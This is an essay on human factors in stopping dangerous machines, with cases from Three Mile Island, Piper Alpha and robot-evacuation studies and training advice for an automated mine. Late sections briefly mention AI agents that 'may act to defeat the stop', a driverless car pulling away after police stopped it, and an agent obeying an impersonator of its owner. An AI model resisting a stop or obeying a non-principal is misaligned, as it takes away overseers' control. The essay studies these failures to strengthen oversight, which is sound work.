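People may not notice or admit that they are under stress. In *Assessing Workers' Mental Stress in Hand-over Activities during Human-robot Collaboration*, Lu, Xie and colleagues therefore measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats under stress. Eight adults aged 20 to 32 took bottles from a robot arm and sorted them by flavour. The arm moved at 50 or 100 centimetres a second, approached from the front or the right, and followed one of three paths. The table gives the average response, scaled to each person's highest reading.

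| Comparison | Lower response | Higher response |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow: 0.482 | Fast: 0.672 |
| Direction | From the front: 0.511 | From the side: 0.646 |
| Path | Arm first draws back towards its base: 0.493 | Arm halts for two seconds on the way: 0.649 |

Speed had the clearest effect, and participants also reported more frustration and time pressure when the arm moved fast. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the front and the side, although their skin responses did.

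Lu and colleagues recommend that robots avoid sudden, unpredictable stops. Their evidence is weak because the two paths in the last row differ in shape as well as in the halt. They found no significant difference in the fairer comparison, with an arm that took the same direct route without halting, though with eight participants they could easily have missed a moderate effect. A protective stop has to be sudden, and designers should not soften one on this evidence to keep people calm.

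Skin conductance measures arousal, which can come from surprise or effort as well as fear. The experiment supports making a robot slow and visible for people's comfort, but it did not measure control errors, so it cannot establish whether a stressed worker is more likely to press the wrong button.

### Evidence that fear causes errors

Some of the best experimental evidence comes from outside robotics. In 2011 the Dutch researchers Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans had 27 police officers shoot at an opponent who, in some trials, fired back with coloured soap cartridges. The officers were more anxious in those trials, and before special training they also shot less accurately. The researchers created the threat and measured its effect on a skilled action, so the evidence linking anxiety to error is direct. The size of the effect could be quite different for someone operating a truck's control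 panel at the mine.

The link between fear and how people operate dangerous machines is mostly inferred from accidents. A controller who fails to stop a truck may have been afraid of the shift boss or may not have understood the screen. Asking the controller afterwards is of limited help, because the controller has an interest in the answer. The accident at Three Mile Island is unusually well documented. Nobody measured how frightened the operators were, but their testimony and training make it fairly clear which danger they were trying to avoid.

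### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened. The reactor then shut itself down, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

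About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began sending about 3,800 litres of water a minute into the cooling system. Roughly two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 380 litres a minute, although the automatic response had been correct.

His reason involved the pressuriser, a tank attached to the cooling system. It normally contains water beneath a cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. If water fills the whole system, including the tank, the cushion disappears and pressure becomes hard to control. Operators call this "going solid", and they had been trained to prevent it. They also used the water level in the tank to judge how much water was in the whole system.

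In this accident that guide was wrong. Water was escaping through the valve on top of the tank, while steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed more water into the tank from below, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. Frederick later testified that the rising level made him think "we were soon going to have a solid system". The falling pressure indicated a leak, but the crew trusted the level.

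The training had taught the operators to fear overfilling, but not when running dry was the greater danger. It had also never shown them a leak that made the level rise. The crew later said they had not met this combination of events in the plant or in a simulator. A technical manager who arrived at 4:45 a.m. had never seen a high level with low pressure either. More than 100 alarms had sounded within minutes, which made the few useful signs harder to pick out. One was a hot drain pipe below the relief valve, but the crew discounted it because a small leak had kept that pipe warm for some time.

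A fear of breaking the machine then made matters worse. Shortly after 5 a.m. the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage to the pumps or pipes, so they followed their training and switched off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later. This ended the forced flow of water through the core. The water around the top of the core later boiled away, and about half of the core melted.

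Frederick describes the operators as acting on a reasoned belief rather than panicking, and a calm person with the same training might well have made the same decision. Their fear came from what they had learned to prioritise, so teaching them to stay calm would not have corrected it. They needed to know that an uncovered core is far worse than a full pressuriser, and which readings indicate that the core is losing water.

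In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier as Three Mile Island's, had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. The reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. Early in 1978, an engineer at the supplier wrote that operators needed clearer instructions on when to reduce emergency cooling, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

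The mine could make the same mistake by teaching its controllers that their top priority is never to block the ramp. A controller with that priority may keep a truck moving after its brakes begin to fade. Trainers should tell controllers plainly that a blocked ramp or a wrecked truck is better than a runaway.

### The evacuation experiment

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested overtrust in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot led each participant to a meeting room, guiding half of them well and half badly. While the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

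Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) describes an experiment in which people opened the door to find a robot, lit with red LEDs, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave by the door they had come in through, which had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

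The researchers then made the robot's faults more obvious in small follow-up trials. Most people still followed a robot that an experimenter had told them was broken. In the most extreme version, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Two went there, and two left by the way they had come in. The other two stood beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, which shows that overtrust can look like freezing.

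The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several other explanations the researchers offered for the result. People may have guessed the fire was fake, followed out of politeness, or thought following was part of the experiment. Many were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The main comparison was between a good robot and a bad one, so it could not show whether people would have followed a human guide or an illuminated arrow just as readily.

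The sample was also small. All 13 people who had seen the robot fail still followed it, but with so few participants, the true share who would refuse could be as high as about a fifth. The experiment is strong evidence that overtrust is possible, but much weaker evidence of how common it would be in a real fire or among trained operators.

### Later tests of overtrust

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* seems to conflict with online experiments by some of the same researchers. Wagner et al. (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, describe a virtual maze in which people could choose to follow a robot to the exit. In one version, participants could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In another, they were told that their character would survive only if they found the exit in time. After the robot had failed once, decisions to follow it fell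 by 30% in the bonus version and by 50% in the emergency version.

A single mistake by the robot deterred many people from relying on it in the maze, but nobody in the smoke-filled building. One difference is that the robot in the maze had failed at the same task people then had to trust it with again, while the one in the building had failed at an easy errand before the emergency. This fits the researchers' finding, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, that the only way to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. However, the on-screen maze and the building differ in many other ways, and nobody has separated the effects of them all.

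The maze also showed that people may follow a robot they do not trust. Some participants in the bonus version said they had lost trust in the robot but used it again because they thought poor guidance was better than none. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* treats the percentage of people who follow a robot as a measure of both its usefulness and their trust in it. This measure is convenient, but it may count people who distrust the robot and follow it only because they have no better option.

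A robot can change people's behaviour by what it tells them, without becoming more reliable. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which a crowd went one way and the robot pointed another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. In another simulated evacuation, with 319 participants, a robot that had made a mistake could regain people's trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving them an extra reason to trust it. This worked if the robot said these things when it asked people to follow it again, but not if it said them immediately after the mistake.

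Most of this work comes from overlapping groups of researchers and takes place on screens, so it explores the original result more than it replicates it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) still describes overtrust as demonstrated, but says many factors remain unexplained and staging evacuations in person is daunting.

The timing result is worth trying at the mine. A controller who learned in January that dust interferes with the trucks' sensors may not think of it in June, so a message such as "dust ahead: obstacle detection reduced" would be more useful when the truck is about to enter the dust. But a persuasive message that the truck has everything under control could be dangerous, because the controller may believe it even when it is false.

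### Why people put off an emergency stop

An emergency stop can be expensive. Stopping a truck at the mine may lose a few minutes' haulage, while Hoshi and Sugimoto point out that a chemical plant may take several days to stop. The operator may also have to explain the stop to an annoyed manager. An accident that the operator might have prevented is much worse, but the operator can't be sure it will happen, whereas a needless stop is certain to cause trouble.

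We can put numbers on this with the rule used earlier for machines that overrule people. The mine wants a truck stopped if the chance of a fatal collision is more than about one in 10,000. Suppose a contractor feels that a public reprimand for a needless stop would be a hundredth as bad as such a collision. Even a careful and well-informed contractor will then stop the truck only if the chance of a collision is above about 1%, which is about 100 times the mine's threshold. The mine can lower the contractor's threshold by making restarts quick and not reprimanding people for needless stops.

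Uncertainty about the restart adds to the reluctance. If nobody at the mine has restarted a truck after an emergency stop in the past year, the controller may fear a long, embarrassing recovery and will tend to wait for more evidence. Hoshi and Sugimoto advise a person who wavers to stop the machine early instead.

### Pausing or slowing the machine first

Operators who have only one drastic command will save it for drastic situations. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues for milder interventions that change a machine's behaviour for a limited time and then let it resume. His main example is a car that parks itself. The driver could pause it while young children walk past, steer it by hand temporarily to avoid tree roots, or make it keep a greater distance from obstacles during that one manoeuvre.

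The mine could give its controllers similar commands:

- **Slow:** the truck halves its speed for the next 500 metres.
- **Hold:** the truck stops at the next safe place and waits for the controller.
- **Widen:** the truck keeps twice the usual distance from other vehicles until it reaches the crusher.

Operators can use these commands when they have doubts that do not yet justify a stop, such as when a truck takes a bend rather wide. The commands also reduce operators' fear of overruling the automation, because the truck keeps steering and braking itself.

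Milder commands take time to fail, though. Hoshi and Sugimoto describe machines that try to correct a problem before stopping, because stopping costs production. If an accident would happen at time *T*, stopping takes *t*₁ and the attempted correction takes *t*₂, the correction has to begin no later than

*T* − *t*₁ − *t*₂

At 40 kilometres an hour, a controller has to notice a stationary vehicle when it is at least 8.3 seconds ahead of the truck to stop in time. If ordering "slow" and seeing whether the truck obeys takes another 10 seconds, the controller should try "slow" only when the vehicle is more than about 18 seconds, or 200 metres, ahead. If the vehicle is closer, the controller should order an immediate stop. Controllers cannot do this sum under pressure, so the screen should offer only "stop" once the truck is too close to try "slow" first.

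People must also not rely on a milder command when they approach a truck. Herrmann likes interventions that end by themselves, because nobody can then forget to return the machine to normal. That is sensible for a parked car's safety margin, but if a truck's pause ran out while a mechanic stood behind it, the truck could kill him. At the mine, "slow" may expire on its own but "hold" may not, and anyone who approaches the truck still needs to lock it out.

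Operators who often use a mild command may trust the machine too little, which Herrmann says creates extra work and makes the person and machine perform worse together. Frequent use may equally mean that the machine needs changing. If controllers slow trucks 20 times a month at the same bend, the mine should check the speed limit there before it retrains the controllers. Herrmann argues from examples, not experiments, so a mine that adds these commands should watch whether people begin to choose "slow" when they ought to stop.

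### A training sequence for the mine

The order of training matters because very frightened people learn little from a lecture on sensors, and people who practise only the easy parts become overconfident. The sequence below is an example, and the mine should adjust the intervals based on its own results.

| Stage | Exercise | When |
|---|---|---|
| Graded exposure | Stand beside a locked-out truck, then watch from behind a barrier as a moving truck brakes for a dummy | Before working on the roads |
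| Limits | Try to predict which objects a truck will miss, then see it miss some of them in a closed area | Before working on the roads, and after every software update |
| Simulated faults | Deal with brake fade, frozen maps and wrong advice from the software | Every three months |
| Startle | Meet a sudden fault at an unannounced moment in the simulator | Every three months |
| Manual practice | Drive a truck and plan its route without the map | Every month |
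| Using the stop | Stop a real truck, release the stop and take part in the restart | Every month |

Graded exposure comes from the treatment of phobias, where it works well and its effects can last for years. In 1989 the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported on 20 patients who had each had a single session, averaging about two hours. About four years later, 90% were much improved or had recovered completely. He had no untreated group for comparison. Phobias are also fears out of proportion to the danger, whereas a 400-tonne truck can kill. The mine should aim to help workers act near a truck without trying to remove their fear of standing in front of it.

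Letting people see a machine fail is more effective than telling them about its limits. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant using software that diagnosed faults. They told everyone that the software could be wrong, but only some participants saw it make mistakes during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though they still did not check everything, and the experiment did not follow them for months afterwards. The result is still a good reason to include wrong advice in simulator training, and to vary the errors so that operators do not learn to distrust only one kind.

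### Training for startle and pressure

Startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden event, can disrupt a person's thinking for several seconds. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and largely kept it up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators inferred from recordings of the pilots' voices and actions that startle had played a major part in the crew's loss of control.

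Predictable drills are poor preparation for such an event. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three well-practised emergencies. The pilots responded well when each emergency came as it had in training, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied a good deal between pilots. The mine's controllers should therefore not know which fault is coming, or whether one is coming. They also need a simple first response, such as stopping the truck before working out what is wrong. Stopping would not suit an aircraft, but with most trucks it gives the controllers time to think.

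The effects of practice under pressure can last for months. In the Dutch experiment, some police officers trained against an opponent who fired back, while the others trained without that threat. Afterwards, only the second group still lost accuracy under threat, and the difference remained in a second test four months later. The three-month interval in the mine's plan is shorter than that, but nobody has shown that the benefit lasts as long for people who supervise trucks.

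Instructors should not humiliate controllers when putting them under pressure. A controller who freezes in front of colleagues and gets a poor mark for it may become more afraid of blame, which would undo part of the training. The instructor can replay the event and let the controller try again. Some exercises should end with nothing wrong, because controllers who face a disaster in every session may start stopping trucks needlessly.

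### Keeping manual skill

Automation erodes some skills faster than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

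In a larger review of 53 articles, published in 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues also found that skills fade steadily without use, and that performance declines more on mental tasks than on physical ones. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person below about nine in ten newly trained people. Most of the tasks had little to do with heavy vehicles, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much skill a truck driver would lose.

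The monthly session should therefore require a driver to judge the load, choose a speed for the slope and decide where to stop if the brakes weaken. An hour of driving round an empty yard would train the wrong skill. Controllers should direct a few trucks by radio with the map switched off, in an area closed to other traffic. This practice loses some production and has its own risks, so the mine should try it in a simulator first.

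### Practising the stop without blame

It is reasonable to expect that people are more likely to use a stop if they have used it before and know what follows. This has not been measured for mine trucks, but Zhang and colleagues' review of automated cars found that drivers responded faster the second time they had to take over. A poster about the stop button doesn't let people handle the handset or go through an ordinary restart.

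Once a month, everyone who works near the trucks should stop a moving one at a time they choose. They should watch how far it travels before stopping, because many will have expected it to stop almost at once. They then release the stop and hear the controller order the restart. The mine should record the lost minutes as training time so that they don't count against the shift boss's target. People who stop work outside the drill also need formal protection, but staff are more likely to believe in that protection once they have pressed the button and heard no complaint.

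Managers should take their turn pressing the button in front of their staff. When somebody stops a truck for a danger that turns out not to exist, the controller should thank them and ask what they saw, because the answer may reveal a confusing signal or a blind spot. Practice must never give people a reason to ignore a stop, so the controller treats every one as real, including those during the monthly exercise.

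## Setting the chain of command for stopping and restarting

People who know how to stop a machine still lose time if they are unsure whose decision it is. On the night of 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea while two connected platforms, Tartan and Claymore, went on pumping oil. The fire killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

### Piper Alpha and its neighbours

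The disaster began with a restart. After a pump failed at about 9:45 p.m., the night shift apparently switched on a standby pump that was out of service for maintenance. They did not know that the day shift had removed its safety valve and covered the gap with a metal plate that was not fully tightened. The public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, summarised in *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of fuel, mostly propane, probably leaked out before exploding at about 10 p.m. The explosion started an oil fire.

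The Tartan and Claymore platforms sent their oil ashore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. An emergency valve on Piper Alpha seems not to have closed tightly, so their oil flowed backwards and fed the fire, which was heating Piper Alpha's gas pipes. The first gas pipe burst at about 10:20. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40, and Claymore at about 11:00.

*Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF's study of the conditions behind major accidents, cites Cullen's finding that the pipe would probably have burst later if the neighbouring platforms had stopped their oil flow before 10:20. He was less sure that stopping it after that would have helped. Nobody can say how many lives the delay would have saved.

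The delay has three possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, a later retelling, the neighbouring crews could see the fire but did not feel empowered to shut down without instructions from shore. The rules may have allowed them to, but a manager who thinks he must telephone first is as slow to act as one who lacks the authority.

The explosion cut Piper Alpha's communications almost at once. Staff on the two neighbouring platforms could see the flames but didn't know that their own oil was feeding them. Cullen had the impression that senior staff on both platforms had never prepared for such an emergency. A simple rule to stop sending oil whenever a connected platform catches fire or goes silent could have made up for the missing information.

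Production pressure is the hardest explanation to establish. SINTEF lists economic pressure at Occidental, which ran Piper Alpha and Claymore, among the conditions behind the disaster. But Texaco's Tartan platform also kept pumping, so pressure inside Occidental cannot be the whole explanation.

### Five decisions to make in advance

A sample company policy in IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* has four steps: stop, notify, correct, resume. A mine also has to name a person for each step. The table expands the mine's authority table to include the decisions between a stop and a restart.

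| Decision | Rule at the mine |
|---|---|
| Who may stop a truck? | Anyone with a handset |
| On what evidence? | Any doubt about whether someone could get hurt, even if the cause is unclear |
| Whom do they tell? | The controller, by radio, as soon as the truck has stopped; the controller repeats the message and holds other traffic |
| Who investigates? | Someone who does not answer for the shift's haulage, with the person who pressed the button |
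| Who may restart? | The controller, after the investigator has dealt with the danger and everyone has released their stop |

The investigator should be independent because a shift boss who is behind on haulage has a reason to find nothing wrong. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* also advises companies to investigate every stop. An investigation can be short: if a surveyor stopped a truck because a mechanic was behind it, the investigator can check that the mechanic has left and write two lines in the log. Requiring an hour of paperwork for each stop would discourage people from stopping machines.

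The rules must also cover what happens when nobody answers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, describes a London railway's rule book from 1898. If a train stalled, its guard had to walk back and fix small explosive charges to the rail. The driver of a following train who heard one go off had to stop and then proceed cautiously, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The platforms near Piper Alpha, by contrast, kept operating when they lost contact with it. The mine should follow the railway's example and require a controller who cannot reach a crew working on a haul road to stop the trucks there.

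### Why restarting needs more permission

A person can stop a truck knowing only that something looks wrong in one place, but whoever restarts it is vouching that the truck will be safe everywhere it could go.

A calculation shows how much the permission rule matters. Suppose three people each judge a situation correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent.

| Situation | Any one of them may give the order | All three must agree |
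|---|---|---|
| A truck needs to stop | It stops 99.9% of the time | It stops 73% of the time |
| A truck must not restart | It restarts 27% of the time | It restarts 0.1% of the time |

The people are equally good in every cell. Requiring agreement blocks nearly all the dangerous restarts, but it also blocks more than a quarter of the necessary stops and delays the rest. Letting anyone stop the truck causes more needless stops, but these are tolerable for the mine. The benefit for restarts shrinks if the three people do not judge independently, for example because they are all looking at the same map.

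Restarts also need care because a machine is often in an unusual state after a stop. In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance when they overfilled a distillation column, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. According to SINTEF, the liquid reached about 48 metres, but the gauge could measure only up to 2.7 metres and showed the level falling. The control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. BP had also chosen not to install an automatic shutdown for overfilling, which SINTEF connects with years of cost-cutting. Requiring permission to restart would have done little good with that gauge and such a tired operator. Before a truck moves, the mine should check its brakes, sensors and radio, and whether the controller is fit to supervise it.

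The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States set no date for the aircraft's return. As Perez explains, the regulator lifted it only after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before flying again. The mine should likewise make restarting depend on specified corrections instead of a set time. Setting a restart for three o'clock can encourage people to stop looking for the problem then, even if they haven't found it.

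### When a wrong stop can kill

The case for letting anyone stop a machine depends on needless stops doing little harm. Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption, which differ partly in how much harm a needless one does.

| Kind | Example | Effect of a sudden stop | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Usually safe, though riders can fall | Anyone present |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Can release pressure, heat or toxic gas | Trained operators, regulators and courts |
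| Networked | Railway | Can endanger other trains | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers respond |
| Distributed | AI agents that act through many online services | May leave part of the activity running | Several companies, each for its own part |

AI agents also differ from the other examples because they may act to defeat the stop. A machine can combine several of these kinds. A mine truck is a simple case when it is alone on a flat road, but a networked one when it is on a ramp with other trucks behind it.

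A stop can also remove whatever was keeping a machine safe. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood unattended on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few handbrakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down the burning locomotive was reasonable, but someone also needed to secure the train.

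If a wrong stop can kill, a company can let everyone raise the alarm but leave the shutdown to someone who knows the safe sequence. California does this at oil refineries, where any employee may recommend shutting down a unit and the qualified operator in charge of it may order the shutdown. But the operator may not respond, so an alarm that only sends a message needs a quick and obvious reply. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The doors stayed shut and nobody seemed to answer, so about 13 people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

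Toyota's production-line cord is a useful compromise. A worker who notices a fault pulls the cord, which calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops when the car reaches the end of that workstation, unless the leader has solved the problem and cancelled the call. This gives the leader a chance to avoid a needless stop. The delay is acceptable for a badly fitted door, but the process would be far too slow for a truck heading towards a surveyor.

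### Handing over an unfinished stop

Piper Alpha's night shift knew that the paperwork for the standby pump's maintenance had been started but the work had not. They apparently did not know about a second work permit, which covered the missing safety valve. The valve belonged one floor up and about 15 metres from the pump, so they would not have noticed from the pump that it was missing. Staff filed suspended permits in the safety office by trade instead of by location, so even an operator who went to look might have missed the right one.

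The official procedure required maintenance and production staff to inspect the work together and sign the permit. But both groups were busy handing over to their next shifts, so maintenance workers had got into the habit of signing permits and leaving them for someone else to find. According to Macleod and Richardson, a fatal accident on the platform ten months earlier had exposed weaknesses in the permits and the handovers. Cullen criticized the operator for taking the absence of reported problems as a sign that the permit system was working (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

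At the mine, the outgoing and incoming controllers should go through every stopped truck by location, and the incoming controller should repeat back who stopped each one and why. They should do this before the outgoing controller starts any other end-of-shift tasks.

If a surveyor goes home without releasing a stop and the truck cannot move until morning, someone will look for a way round the rule. The surveyor should therefore hand responsibility for the stop to a named person on the next shift, by telephone if necessary, and that person should inspect the truck before releasing the stop. The controller should not be able to cancel the stop alone, because the controller most wants the truck back.

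### Whether people use the right to stop

Many employers now give workers stop-work authority, the right to halt an operation they think is unsafe without asking permission. Having this right does not ensure that people use it. On 27 February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened round his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. A few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did. McCluskey died ten days later.

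In July another rider got caught in the same escalator, and someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. The transit authority had run a campaign in the meantime to publicize the buttons. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage or a more alert passer-by.

Trained professionals hesitate too. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others presumably end in a normal landing, which would lead pilots to believe that continuing is safe.

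Evidence from ordinary workplaces is thinner. *Only When Employees Feel Supported Will They Step Up* cites a 2016 study by Ragain, who found that employees want to speak up about danger but often don't because they lack the skills to do it effectively. ISHN's *The Stop Work Authority Approach*, a trade article, adds that people hesitate to interrupt a more experienced colleague, and that each bystander may leave it to someone else. Safety+Health reports that one American drilling and environmental firm has about 30 stop-work incidents a year and rewards employees who use their stop-work authority well. We can't tell whether 30 is a lot without knowing how many dangerous situations the firm's workers saw.

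Fear of retaliation may deter workers from stopping a machine. Safety+Health mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. An opinion piece, The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, claims that offshore managers before Piper Alpha controlled workers largely through fear and intimidation. Neither source shows how many stops retaliation prevents, because there is no record of the stops workers decided not to make. A mine can at least check what happened to people who used the stop button. If those who stopped trucks last year got worse shifts or lost their contracts, a written promise of protection will not persuade others to do the same.

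The effect of rank is easier to study in aircraft, where crews have a clear order of seniority. In 2012 Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote published a survey of 1,751 crew members at a European airline. First officers and senior cabin crew were the most likely to stay silent about a safety problem, and captains were the least likely. Reasons for silence included fear of damaging relationships and of being punished. The first officers' silence is worrying because they are usually best placed to notice a captain's mistake.

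### Crew resource management

In March 1977, a KLM captain began taking off in fog at Tenerife without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway. The captain said it had and kept going, and the collision killed 583 people. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management, which trains junior crew to voice doubts and captains to invite and act on them. Crews commonly learn to escalate by asking a question, then naming the danger, then proposing an action and, if the captain still does nothing, taking control.

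In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 serious airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying fairly equally. One explanation is that first officers find it harder to correct a captain than captains do to correct a first officer. Another is that captains may have taken the controls in more difficult conditions.

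Reviews by Eduardo Salas and colleagues in 2001 and 2006 found that people generally liked crew resource management training and often behaved better in simulators afterwards. The studies could not establish whether the training reduced accidents, because fatal airline accidents are too rare and too many other things changed at the same time.

The mine needs this training mostly for conversations between the controller and the shift boss. A surveyor with a handset can stop a truck without persuading anyone, whereas the flight engineer at Tenerife had to change his captain's mind within seconds.

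### Perez's count of AI incidents

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and had two language models from rival companies classify each one separately. He removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing stopped the system while the harm continued | 972 |
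| A company, regulator, court or service provider stopped it | 209 |
| An automatic cutoff stopped it | 32 |

Of the 972 cases in which no stop was used, 340 had one available and 632 could have had one but didn't. Perez attributes 506 of those 632 to missing legal or institutional authority and the other 126 to missing technology. His main conclusion is therefore that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem.

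His own figures support the opposite conclusion for machines that can injure people. Technology was the missing element in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm and in 30 of the 35 involving highly autonomous systems. Chatbots caused some of the physical harm, for instance by giving bad medical advice, but most of the highly autonomous systems were vehicles and robots. A clearer chain of command would not have given these machines the sensors or brakes they lacked.

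The legal result also depends on Perez's decision to count harm from deepfakes and similar material as a legal gap. Perez acknowledges that many of these cases could count as technical gaps instead.

The 80% of incidents without a stop may overstate how often people fail to stop dangerous AI systems, because a machine that someone halts before it hurts anyone is less likely to enter a catalogue of harms. The catalogue also favours recent and visible incidents.

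Using language models to code the cases adds further uncertainty. The models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of cases, but two coders who each chose "no stop" at random four times in five would both choose it in 64% of cases. The models' answers about whether a stop had been feasible matched only about 60% of the time. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the physical and highly autonomous cases himself. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases in which the models' answers had matched, and changed five. Errors of this size probably don't explain the large difference between legal and technical gaps for physical harm, but they may explain small differences.

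### Emergency crews and other outsiders

A firefighter may have the authority to clear a road but no way to move a driverless car blocking it. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, July 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator identified a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from manufacturers. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that new Texas rules will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets.

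These measures put the duty on companies, which control the cars. But a fire crew can't rely on a response plan that fails when the company is overloaded, as Waymo was during the San Francisco blackout. Crews therefore need a way to stop a car, keep it still and move it without waiting for remote staff.

In 2022 a police officer stopped a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco, and the car then pulled away. This is one of the two cases that Perez classifies as a machine resisting a stop. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to pull over. If so, the car was following its design, and the officer's undisputed authority was of little use without a way to hold the car in place.

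Giving outsiders more control creates a risk of impersonation. Perez describes a software agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A car should accept a signal to stop from almost anyone standing in the road, because a false signal usually does little harm. It should require proof, such as a code issued to fire crews, before letting someone drive it away.

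The mine can give visiting fire crews a handset at the gate and a contact who stays on the radio. It also has to tell them what still needs to be done after a shutdown. The firefighters at Lac-Mégantic followed the railway's instructions, but nobody secured the train.

### Whether good organisation is enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and are also so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

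Perrow thought that such a system needs two kinds of command that no organisation can combine. People on the spot must be free to use their judgement, because the system's parts can interact in unexpected ways. But control must also be central and obedience rehearsed, because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous operations safely, including air traffic control and US aircraft carriers. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. They found that people followed rank in routine work, but when something went wrong, whoever knew most made the decisions. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior.

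These studies show that an organisation can combine strict rank with a universal right to stop, but not that this prevents disasters, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Perrow's theory, in turn, is hard to disprove, since a plant without an accident may simply not have had one yet. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident. He uncovered a series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

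Piper Alpha partly supports each side. Oil flowing backwards through a faulty valve is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But the weaknesses in permits and handovers had already come to light after a man's death, and a better organisation could have fixed them.

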